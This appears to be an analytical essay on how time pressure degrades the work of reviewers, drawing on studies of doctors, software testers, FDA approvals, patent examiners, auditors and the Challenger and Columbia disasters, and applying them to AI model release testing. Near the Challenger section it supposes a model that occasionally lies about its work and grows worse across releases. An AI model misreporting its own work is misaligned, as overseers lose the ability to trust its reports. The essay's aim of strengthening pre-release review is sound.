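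The difficulty of the cases probably explains another weak result. Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, gave 39 emergency physicians two written cases and asked for their three most likely diagnoses. Some had 62 seconds to read each case and others had no limit. The limit had no statistically significant effect on whether they named the right diagnosis (p = 0.09). But 82% of the doctors named the right diagnosis in one case, a blood clot in the lung, and only 9% did in the other, a chronic lung disease. Neither case left much room for a time limit to make a difference, and the researchers dropped the harder one from their main analysis.

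Among the doctors who named the clot, those with the time limit were more likely to rank it first. This could mean that hurried doctors settle on a leading explanation sooner, which helps when that explanation is correct. However, the estimate is very rough, and the odds ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 121. It also leaves out the doctors who missed the clot, which can distort the comparison as dropping slow players did in the public goods game.

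Skill can also protect people. In another experiment that Mason and colleagues review, 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors diagnosed cases under fast or slow conditions. The emergency physicians were more accurate, and time pressure made no significant difference to accuracy. In the drift-diffusion model, an expert with v = 2 who halves her threshold makes errors about 5% of the time, the same rate as a less skilled person with v = 1 who keeps the threshold high, and she takes a quarter as long. However, an emergency physician has seen hundreds of heart attacks, and nobody has comparable experience with a fault that first appears in a new AI model. Expertise should therefore protect AI testers best on the failures they already know.

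In three laboratory experiments with 42, 78 and 30 doctors, Alajaji and colleagues found that interrupting doctors halfway through cases had no significant effect on their accuracy. The interruptions were word puzzles at first and later realistic requests from nurses, pharmacists and interns. In the largest experiment, interrupted doctors spent 699 seconds per case, compared with 505 for uninterrupted doctors, so they may have protected their accuracy by taking longer. A tester with a fixed deadline would have to take that time from something else. The researchers added time pressure in the third experiment and still found no harm from interruptions, but with 15 doctors in each group they could have detected only a large effect.

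### Why quick answers are often right

Several researchers have found that doctors tend to reach correct diagnoses faster than wrong ones. In Norman and colleagues' experiment, the wrong ones took 17 seconds longer on average. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, found the same pattern when they compared each doctor's correct diagnoses with that doctor's incorrect ones, so the difference is not just that better doctors are faster. Their 117 residents (doctors in specialist training) took 115 seconds over correct diagnoses and 129 over incorrect ones.

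This experiment doesn't show that deadlines are harmless, because the residents chose their own pace and people spend longer on cases that confuse them. The model shows how quick answers can be more accurate even though hurrying causes more errors. Suppose half of all cases are easy (v = 2) and half are fairly hard (v = 0.5), with a threshold of 1.5 and noise of 1. Wrong answers then take about 49% longer on average than right ones, because almost all of them come from the hard cases. Halving the threshold for every case, which represents hurrying, doubles the overall error rate from 9% to 18%.

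The same problem affects records from ordinary work. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a review of past radiology reports in which scans with errors had taken about as long to report as scans without them (25.8 minutes against 25.0 for CT). There were only 27 CT exams, and if radiologists slow down for confusing scans, the two times can look alike even if rushing causes errors. An AI lab could be misled in the same way by logs of how long testers spent on each evaluation.

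Staal and colleagues' results suggest that testers would be only partly right if a company let them judge for themselves when they need more time. Residents were more confident when they were correct, but a resident's average confidence had almost no relationship to her average accuracy. In van der Vegt and colleagues' experiment, people who felt rushed were less confident whether or not their answers were correct. It is therefore worth recording when a tester finishes a rushed test with low confidence, but high confidence is a poor reason to skip a second look.

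### Software testers

Software testing is the closest of these fields to the work in an AI lab, and the experiments there are more favorable to time pressure. Mika Mäntylä and colleagues (2014) had 54 people design test cases for a program and look for faults in its requirements (the written description of what the program should do), with and without time pressure. Under pressure, people got more done per unit of time, with a large gain in test design (1.28 standard deviations) and a medium one in the requirements review (0.65). The researchers found no significant drop in the quality of the results and no significant rise in frustration.

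They concluded that moderate pressure for limited periods can help with well-structured, straightforward tasks. The type of task and the duration of the pressure both matter. Running a fixed set of tests on an AI model is well structured, and a little pressure might stop people from polishing results that are already good enough. But working out why a model lied in one conversation out of a thousand is not a structured task, and a launch push at an AI company can last much longer than an experiment.

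Testers tend to check that software does what it should, which is a form of confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. If the requirements call for a ten-digit phone number, a confirming test would be to enter ten digits, and a disconfirming test would be to try something the requirements don't mention, such as pasting in a paragraph. Iflaah Salman and colleagues (2019) asked 42 graduate students to design tests from a specification, some under time pressure. The students wrote far more confirming than disconfirming tests, but time pressure did not significantly increase the imbalance.

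When Salman and colleagues later interviewed twelve professional testers, however, time pressure came up as one reason they stick to tests that confirm the program works. Both findings could be correct. The students may have had little inclination to try to break the program even with time to spare, so time pressure would have changed little, whereas experienced testers who normally try strange inputs could drop that habit when rushed. Or the professionals may have been wrong about their own behavior. The experiment does at least suggest that a longer schedule will not make testers more adversarial if nobody has taught or asked them to be.

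A company can also respond to a short schedule by adding people. In an experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen (2013), 130 students tested software by hand, some in a fixed two-hour slot and others for as long as they liked. Five time-limited testers, working 10 hours in total, found 71% more defects than one unhurried tester working 9.9 hours. The gain may have come from the number of testers rather than the hurry, since five people try a wider variety of things than one, and five unhurried testers might have found even more. Multiple testers also tend to report the same defects, and someone has to sort through the reports. But for work that a team can divide into independent pieces, several rushed testers may well be better than one patient tester.

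### Groups that discuss what everyone already knows

A group usually decides whether to release a model, or at least advises on it, and its members know different things. Suppose three reviewers have all seen a model's good test scores. One has also heard that the model behaved strangely during a long task, another that some of the test questions had leaked into the training data, and the third that the outside testers had used an older version. Each problem seems minor alone, but together they are a good reason to wait. The group can discover this only if all three mention what they know.

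Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. In Garold Stasser and William Titus's original experiment, published in 1985, groups chose among candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers divided the same information among the members, so that the best candidate's strengths were scattered, only 18% did.

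Arithmetic explains part of the difference. Suppose each person mentions each fact she knows with probability p, independently of the others. In a group of n people, a fact that everyone knows comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, while a fact that only one person knows comes up with probability p. If the three reviewers have plenty of time and p is 0.6, the good test scores come up 94% of the time, and all three problems come up 22% of the time. If a short meeting cuts p to 0.3, the test scores still come up 66% of the time, but all three problems come up less than 3% of the time. A shorter discussion therefore weakens the case for waiting much more than the case for release, even if nobody is biased.

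Real groups under pressure also rely on the opinions their members already hold. Janice Kelly and Steven Karau (1999) had groups choose between two invented cholesterol drugs, after giving each member reading meant to influence which drug she would favor. The groups' decisions depended heavily on these initial preferences. Time pressure could make a decision better or worse, depending on the preferences and on how the discussion went. Kelly and Karau argue that this happens because hurry narrows a group's attention to whatever seems most important at that moment, often the information that all the members share and the need to reach agreement.

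Time pressure would therefore do little harm to a group that already leans toward the right answer and whose members share most of the relevant facts. A pre-launch release meeting is less likely to meet those conditions, because its members have spent weeks preparing for the release and only one or two of them may have seen the newest test results.

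## Natural experiments on inspectors and reviewers facing deadlines

Like the people who clear an AI model for release, drug regulators, patent examiners, food inspectors and auditors examine what others have made and decide whether it may go ahead. The time they have often depends on factors such as a promotion or the time of year, which makes natural experiments possible. In all four fields, researchers have found that hurried reviewers let more problems through. The patent evidence is the most convincing, while the drug studies are better known but weaker.

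### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Before 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States, had no deadline for reviewing a new drug. That year Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees. In return, the FDA had to review nine in ten drugs on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. The limit was six months for priority drugs and 12 months for the rest, and the 12-month limit fell to 10 months after 1997.

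Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in each month. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug's chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it dropped nearly twelvefold by the eighth. This peak did not exist before the limit. For other drugs, the peak came in month 12 under the 12-month limit and moved to month 10 when the limit was shortened to 10 months. The deadlines clearly changed when reviewers made their decisions.

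It is much harder to establish whether deadlines also made the decisions worse. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant a withdrawal for safety reasons or a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug label. The FDA then pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. The corrected rates were 15% of 88 drugs near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

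The correction did not overturn the conclusion, but those percentages come from only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 did not belong in their group, the rates would be 10% and 5%, and chance could plausibly explain the difference.

The 2012 paper has the same weakness. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The standard errors imply that the true figures could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 9 for warnings and from 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli repeated the analysis with data they had cleaned and additional explanatory factors, and found the link neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the reanalysis was not neutral, but a result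 that depends on how the data are cleaned and which factors are included is fragile.

A different group of researchers later found that safety problems of all kinds were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near a deadline. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many problems as the rest, probably because drugs with clean results get through quickly, so a quick review isn't dangerous in itself. The main reason to doubt that the deadline caused the harm is that a drug with puzzling trial results takes longer to review, which makes it more likely to be approved near the deadline, and it may cause safety problems later however carefully anyone examines it.

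Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status and how many drugs already treated the same condition. They also compared drugs approved near a deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and the results agreed. This comparison is a better test because drugs that puzzled reviewers presumably took longer before deadlines existed too.

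Two other findings seem to count against an effect of deadlines, but neither is decisive. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. However, the fees also paid for more staff, which could have offset the harm from rushed reviews. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, concluded that, with the data they had, reviewers might have been unable to avoid most later problems. If so, extra time would not have helped. But their study used information that is easy to quantify, and a reviewer with an extra month might well spend it on information that is harder to quantify.

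If deadlines do cause harm, the last steps of the review are a likely place for it. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they were rushing to finish drug labels at the end of reviews. Carpenter and colleagues found that the agency consulted its outside advisory committees less often once it had deadlines. A drug can deserve approval and still hurt people if the label recommends too high a dose or leaves out a dangerous interaction. Similarly, an AI model might be fit for release in principle but be released with a misuse filter that nobody had time to test properly.

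### The December rush

Regulators also hurry when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined thousands of drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also bunched in the last ten days of each month. American approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving and Asian ones in the week before Lunar New Year, but neither holiday had that effect in places that don't celebrate it.

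An official quota is an unlikely explanation, because the FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators like to finish pending work before a new period starts. If they are right, reviewers at an AI company could rush before the holidays even if the company had no launch dates.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. The European estimate is clearly statistically significant, but the American one is borderline. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, drugs approved that month had about 10% more reports on average.

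Popular drugs collect more reports because more people take them, but the effect remained after adjusting for market size in the American data. Drugs approved in December were also no more novel than others. Companies might time their riskiest applications to come due in a busy December, so Cohen and colleagues worked out when each American drug would have been due if the FDA had reviewed it on schedule. Drugs due in December had no more adverse reports than the rest.

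This result counts against strategic timing by companies, but it is also some evidence against Cohen and colleagues' explanation. A December due date should make a December approval more likely, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the drug is. If December reviews are careless, drugs due in December should have at least slightly worse safety outcomes. Reviews often miss their due dates, which would weaken any effect, so the result doesn't refute the explanation. But this comparison is the closest in the paper to random assignment, and it shows no added harm from drugs due in December.

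Cohen and colleagues' estimate that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year is very uncertain. They multiplied 77 drugs approved each December by 1,200 adverse-event reports per drug, treated 20% of the total as excess, and assumed that 7.6% of those excess reports were deaths. But the drug named in a report is only a suspected cause, and the calculation leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

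### Patent examiners who lose time when they are promoted

At the US Patent and Trademark Office, each promotion cuts the time an examiner gets per application by about 10 to 15%, and examiners at the top rank get about half as long as those at the bottom. The average examination takes only 19 hours, according to Frakes and Wasserman.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through promotions that reduced their time per application. Because this compares each examiner with herself, the result can't be due to more lenient examiners happening to have less time. After promotions, examiners scrutinized applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

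Examination time has a large effect on patent grant rates. In data on 1.4 million applications, senior (GS-14) examiners had a grant rate 29% higher than junior (GS-7) examiners, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would lower the patent office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

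The main difficulty is that promotion brings more experience and usually less supervision, as well as fewer hours. Experience alone is an unlikely explanation, since it builds up gradually while the hours drop at each promotion, and a more skilled examiner should not be granting weaker patents. Looser supervision is harder to rule out, because it can also come with a promotion. Even so, this is better evidence than the drug studies, because it covers far more decisions and the loss of time is unrelated to the difficulty of a particular application.

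### Food inspectors and auditors

Food inspectors have reason to hurry when they want to go home. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel analyzed thousands of inspections, including 5,328 that were the first of an inspector's day and 3,618 that were the second. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection in the day, and 5.1% fewer when a visit risked making them finish late.

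The decline over the day may be mostly tiredness, so the 5.1% is the better measure of the effect of hurrying. Both effects are modest. By the fourth visit of the day, an inspector would cite about 9% fewer violations than on the first. Both estimates also assume that the order of visits is unrelated to how clean the kitchens are, since an inspector who left the cleanest kitchens until last would cite fewer violations there without missing any.

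The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, gave some auditors less time to check companies' accounts when it brought forward the deadline for filing annual reports. The limit for larger companies fell from 90 days after the end of their financial year to 75, and later to 60 for the very largest. *Audit time pressure and earnings quality* (Lambert, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that earnings quality then fell, meaning that reported profits became a less reliable guide to how the business was doing. This happened only where the new deadline shortened the time to the audit report. Companies that had always filed early showed no decline, as one would expect if the lost time was responsible.

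The effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate because, as *Unexpected Consequences* points out, the regulations that shortened them in 2003 and 2004 also added to the work of an audit. Auditors also moved staff to the clients covered by the new deadlines, which strained their audits of other companies. This makes the other companies a poor comparison group, because if their audits also got worse, the comparison would understate the harm. An AI company with a single evaluation team could have the same problem, since rushing its main model would take testers away from a smaller one with no launch date.

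### Does hurry favor approval?

More faults getting through does not prove that hurried reviewers lean toward approval. They might just be making more mistakes of every kind, including rejecting things that are fine. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 products, of which 20 have a serious fault:

| Reviewer | Faulty products rejected | Sound products rejected | Total approved | Faulty share of approvals |
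|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 18 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 78 | 2.6% |
| Hurried, more mistakes of both kinds | 14 of 20 | 12 of 80 | 74 | 8.1% |
| Hurried, leaning toward approval | 14 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 84 | 7.1% |

The two hurried reviewers are almost equally dangerous to the public. They differ in how many products they approve, so a researcher who sees only the approved products cannot tell them apart.

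The drug studies can't show whether reviewers lean toward approval near a deadline, because Carpenter and colleagues left out drugs that never won approval, and Cohen and colleagues did not have the dates of rejections. Rejections may surge in December too. The patent study includes failed applications, and it found that the share granted rose as review time fell, which is good evidence of a lean toward approval.

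Frakes and Wasserman's explanation is that the law presumes an application meets the requirements. An examiner who wants to reject it has to find a reason, which takes time. If she runs out of time, the applicant gets the patent. Restaurant inspections are similar, because an inspector has to notice a violation before she can cite it and will rarely invent one. The radiologists who raised fewer false alarms when hurried also fit this pattern.

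If this explanation is right, hurry should favor the outcome that follows when nobody finds a reason to object, which isn't always approval. The Counter mentions that judges tend to become stricter toward the end of the day, which would fit if refusing a request is the easier decision for them. However, the best-known finding of this kind, on Israeli parole hearings, could plausibly be explained instead by the order in which prisoners' cases were heard.

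Hurry can also make reviewers less consistent without making them stricter or more lenient overall. Ibanez and Toffel found that inspectors cited more violations at a restaurant when their previous visit had been to a place with worse compliance. This shows that a schedule can make a reviewer too strict as well as too lenient, although the effect isn't caused by hurry.

Drug approval is a harder case for the theory. A company has to show that its drug is safe and effective, so a regulator who runs out of time should in principle reject it. Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons why regulators might approve it instead. People judge the agency by how many drugs it approves, and nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevented. A rejected company complains at once, whereas side effects may take years to be discovered. About 60% of applications succeed, so approval may also come to feel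 like the normal outcome.

These reasons apply at least as strongly to an AI company. Even where missing evidence counts against release, an urgency norm could push reviewers toward approval. A company could check its own records for this by comparing how often rushed and unhurried reviews end in a delay or a demand for more safeguards. It would have to limit the comparison to similar models, since companies are more likely to allow extra time for models that already worry them.

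### Legal deadlines and launch dates

The FDA can meet its review deadline by rejecting a drug. Carpenter and colleagues note that a rejection shortly before the deadline often just sends work back to the company, at little risk to the agency's reputation. A tester who is unsure the day before a launch can't say no without delaying it, so a launch date probably creates more pressure to approve than the deadlines in the drug studies did.

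Who sets the deadline also matters. The FDA's limits are the same for every drug in a category, and a manufacturer cannot shorten the review to suit its sales plans. An AI company sets its own launch date, sometimes before anyone knows what the tests will show, so in principle the date is easier to move. But no law required the FDA to meet its deadlines, and the agency described them as guidelines that managers could miss, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Approvals still piled up just before the deadlines.

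Announcing a company's earnings before its audit is finished closely resembles announcing a launch date before testing is finished. CFA Institute (2019) reports that before 2002, about 75% of American companies' annual earnings announcements came out on or after the date of the audit report. Most public companies now announce their earnings before the auditors have finished their fieldwork. If the auditors then find a mistake, correcting it means contradicting a figure investors have already seen.

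*An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* reports a controlled experiment with audit partners and senior managers. The auditors were less likely to recommend corrections when the company had already announced its earnings. The proposed explanation is that an early announcement pressures auditors to adopt management's goals as their own, which can happen even when they have enough time. An AI company's testers may feel this pressure even more, since they work for the company whose product they are judging, while auditors belong to a separate firm.

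The effect disappeared when the company's audit committee, the board members who oversee its accounts, got involved in accounting issues and contacted the auditors without being asked, but most audit committees do neither.

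## Production pressure in engineering organizations: field studies and accident inquiries

An engineering team that skips maintenance and sets aside doubts before one launch carries those problems into the next, whereas a patent examiner who runs out of time on one application gets a new allowance for the next. Field studies and accident inquiries describe convincingly how production pressure can wear down an organization's defenses over months or years, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

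### Drift toward the limit of safe operation

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes an organization as operating within three limits: financial failure, unacceptable workload, and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overwork. Both tend to push the organization toward accidents. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and they tend to keep the ones that save money or effort. Working practice can therefore become more dangerous without anyone deciding to take a bigger risk.

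The accident limit is also the hardest of the three to see. Losses show up in the accounts and exhausted staff complain, but neglecting one of a well-designed system's several layers of protection usually has no visible effect while the others hold.

Suppose an automated test and a human reviewer check every release, and each independently misses 10% of serious faults. Together they miss 1%. If the team makes ten releases a year and one in 20 has a serious fault, a fault gets through about once in 200 years. If the reviewer starts to skim and misses half of the faults, one gets through about every 40 years, so she will probably never see any harm from skimming. But if the people who maintain the automated test also cut corners and it misses half too, a fault gets through about every eight years. How much the reviewer can safely skip therefore depends on how much other people are skipping,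 which she may know nothing about.

Rasmussen saw this pattern in the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People in separate parts of the business had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, docking and crew schedules. Each was trying to save money or time, and none could see how their decisions combined. He interpreted the court reports on the Bhopal gas leak and the Chernobyl explosion the same way.

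Those organizations all had disasters, so studying them cannot show how many others drifted and stopped, or never drifted. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. This shows that the theory is internally consistent, but it does not show how common the drift is.

### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors to explain why managers often fail to notice that they are causing a decline in output. They argued that an hour of ordinary work produces output now, while an hour of upkeep (maintenance, training, fixing the causes of defects) protects later output. Cutting upkeep therefore raises output at first and lowers it later.

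Take a team with 40 hours a week, which spends 10 on upkeep and produces 30 units of output in the other 30 hours. Under pressure, it stops the upkeep and works all 40 hours. Its capability, meaning output per hour, then decays by 5% a week:

| Week | Output without upkeep | Total so far | Total with steady upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 | 34.3 | 148 | 120 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 241 | 210 |
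| 10 | 25.2 | 321 | 300 |
| 13 | 21.6 | 389 | 390 |

Weekly output stays above the old level for six weeks, and total output stays ahead for twelve. A manager who judges the decision after a month will conclude that it worked.

If the team goes back to 10 hours of upkeep in week 7, its output that week falls from 29.4 to about 22, and 10 hours is only enough to stop the decline. To recover, the team would have to spend even more time on upkeep and produce even less. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

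The trap also gives managers a false idea of their staff. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager demands more and gets the equivalent of six extra hours of work per person each week. Two come from shorter breaks and four from skipped training and improvement work. The manager sees only the total, so she concludes that her staff had been slacking three times as much as they really were, and that pressure works. Staff make this worse by hiding the shortcuts. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that somebody else's defects would be discovered first.

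For an AI testing team, upkeep would include replacing test questions that have leaked into training data, repairing test software and working out why the last round missed something. A team could skip all of this work for a launch and complete more evaluations than usual. Its evaluations would become less rigorous later, and the decline would be harder to see than a drop in factory output, because a worse test finds fewer faults and so makes the model look better.

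The best evidence for the trap comes from the chemical company Du Pont. In 1991, it found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Years of cost cutting had left mechanics repairing breakdowns instead of preventing them. Some plants then adopted a program that used a simulation game to teach staff to put planned maintenance first. By the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs had fallen by an average of 20% at those plants and risen by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not adopted the program. Plants were not assigned to the program at random, so those that joined may have had better managers to begin with. Still, few studies in this literature have a comparison group like this.

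### When small interruptions pile up

The capability trap takes weeks or years to do its damage. Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, built a model of a team that collapses within minutes. The team faces a stream of interruptions, each of which it knows how to handle, and the ones it has not yet dealt with pile up. In the model,

stress = (pending interruptions / time in which the team wants to clear them) / normal handling rate

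A little stress makes the team work faster, which shrinks the backlog. Beyond a certain point, more stress slows the team, so the backlog grows, which adds stress and slows the team further.

In one simulation, the rate of new interruptions rose by 100% for one minute, and the team recovered. In another, the rate rose by 120% for one minute, and the team never recovered. Until a team reaches the tipping point, it can cope with every extra demand by trying a little harder, so it can't tell from experience that the tipping point is near. A team that is already busy is closer to the tipping point, so a smaller shock can push it over.

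Rudolph and Repenning based the model on cases such as the 1977 collision at Tenerife airport, in which 583 people died. A bomb at another airport had diverted a KLM airliner to Tenerife. Its crew were about to exceed their legal working hours, cloud was drifting across the runway, and the control tower's messages were hard to make out. An experienced crew could have handled any one of these problems, but the captain began takeoff without clearance and hit another airliner.

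The sharp threshold depends on the assumption that performance first rises and then falls with stress. This is the Yerkes-Dodson law, which came from experiments that gave mice electric shocks, and psychologists have disputed how widely it applies. Rudolph and Repenning acknowledge that studies of stress lasting weeks or months often do not show this pattern. Their model is therefore a better guide to an hour when several alarms go off at once than to a long launch push. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms could help in such an hour, because pausing the activity would stop new alarms from arriving.

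### A start-up, operating rooms and software projects

Leslie Perlow spent 19 months observing an internet start-up. *The speed trap* (Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning, 2002) argued that a company's need for speed can come from its own earlier emphasis on speed as well as from its market. The start-up's managers deliberately created a sense of emergency. Quick decisions helped the company grow, and the growth seemed to call for even quicker decisions. Eventually its leaders ignored valid objections because deciding fast had become more important to them than deciding well.

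The company started with four students, reached a value of $125 million and then went bankrupt. It appears to be Versity.com, a lecture-notes business described in the Harvard Gazette's *In business, silence is not golden* (2003). Perlow herself thought the end of the dotcom boom contributed to its failure. A single company that collapsed along with much of its industry can show how a speed trap works, but it is poor evidence of how much harm speed traps do.

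In 1994, David Gaba and colleagues published a survey of anesthesiologists in California, who often decide whether an operation can go ahead while a surgeon waits. They sent it to 647 people, and 47% replied. Of the respondents, 49% had seen a colleague come under pressure to give anesthesia in a way they considered unsafe, according to PSNet's *Production Pressures*. Some described elective operations on patients whom nobody had properly evaluated. The pressure came from surgeons and from anesthesiologists' own desire to get along with them and avoid causing delays.

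The true share of anesthesiologists who had seen unsafe pressure could be anywhere from 23%, if none of those who didn't answer the survey had seen it, to 76%, if all of them had. Even 23% is high enough to worry about. But these figures do not distinguish between seeing such pressure once in a career and seeing it once a week, and the survey did not link the pressure to patient harm. A later survey of anesthesiologists in training found similar pressures, but few people replied and the effect on patients remained unclear, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation.

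In *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) reviewed 102 papers and tallied the findings of those that had measured outcomes in companies or experiments. Nine papers linked time pressure to more efficient work, though two of them found this only up to a point, and two linked it to less efficient work. Nine linked it to lower quality and three to higher quality, but in two of those three the difference could easily have been chance. Time pressure can increase efficiency while reducing quality, since a hurried tester can find more faults per hour but fewer in total.

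A count of papers gives a small experiment as much weight as a study of hundreds of projects, and this one includes Mäntylä's experiments, which are already cited in the evidence on software testers above. Still, the count is consistent with the drug, patent and audit studies in that less time tends to mean lower quality. Kuutila and colleagues suspect that quality falls simply because people spend less time on the work.

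The harm from time pressure seems to depend on the task. Kuutila and colleagues discuss a telecom company where time pressure was given as the root cause of 40% of defects overall, but 70% of badly designed algorithms and only 17% of missing or wrong functions. These figures rest on someone's opinion of what caused each defect, but the pattern is plausible, because a missing function is easy to spot against a list of requirements, while a subtle error takes thought to find.

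Moderate pressure can also help. In a study of 66 company projects, some budget pressure shortened development, while too much lengthened it. In a survey of software teams, teamwork improved with pressure up to a point and then declined, though not in teams whose leaders were good at pacing and coordinating the work. In an experiment, people under high time pressure were less willing to continue a failing project, so hurry doesn't always favor carrying on. A deadline can make people give up on something that isn't working if stopping saves time.

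### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers reconstructed the decision to launch.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, knew that O-rings had suffered damage on earlier flights and that some of the worst damage had come on the coldest launch so far, when the joint was at 53°F. The forecast for January 28 was far colder. The evening before, the engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F.

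NASA had postponed this Challenger flight three times and called it off once. The agency had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. Lawrence Mulloy, a NASA manager, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk in private. During the break, one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then recommended the launch, against their engineers' advice. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. The NASA officials with the final say never heard about the dispute.

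The engineers' case had looked weak that evening, partly because a much warmer flight had also had a damaged joint. But the participants had focused on flights with damage and left out those without any. When the commission later looked at all the flights, it found O-ring damage on all four at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The commission chose the cutoff between cold and warm after seeing the data, so that figure somewhat overstates the evidence, but the pattern would still have been a strong reason to wait.

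Time pressure only partly explains why nobody made this comparison. The engineers had a few hours to prepare for the teleconference, but the 53°F flight had taken place a year earlier.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that he and his colleagues had to prove the Challenger launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. NASA's own rules put the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch, but it shifted to the engineers during one conversation.

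### Did NASA choose the schedule over safety?

After reviewing years of NASA's records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that, contrary to the popular account, the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. They had followed the agency's procedures, and the risk seemed acceptable to them because of how they and the engineers had treated earlier warnings.

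The space shuttle's design did not allow for O-ring erosion, but engineers first found it in 1981. They studied the damage, found that the joint still had a safety margin, and classified the risk as acceptable. The next flights came back safely. When worse damage appeared, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted and accepted it too. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*: people come to treat a departure from what they expected as normal because nothing bad has followed from it. Some of the engineers who opposed Challenger's last launch had helped accept the earlier damage.

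The two accounts imply different things about whether a looser schedule would have saved the crew. It might have if managers chose the schedule over safety that night. But if years of reassuring analyses had already made the damage look ordinary, an unhurried team with the same history might also have launched.

In Vaughan's account, production pressure had become part of how people at NASA understood their jobs, so flying with known problems seemed like normal engineering. Her explanation fits the years before the Challenger launch better than it fits the teleconference. By then the engineers had said that the cold was outside their experience, and managers pressed them until the recommendation changed. Production pressure helps explain why the managers wanted to doubt the warning, which normalization had made unconvincing to them.

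An AI company could follow the same path without rushing any decision. Suppose testers find that a model occasionally lies about its work, and the company releases it with a note in the system card. Nothing terrible happens. When the next model lies slightly more often, the company will naturally compare it with the last one and may never ask how much lying would be too much.

### Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck and damaged the left wing during launch. The investigation took nearly seven months and included more than 200 formal interviews, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary*.

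Foam had broken loose on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to see it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece hit a booster on another shuttle. NASA launched twice more, the second time with Columbia, before resolving the problem.

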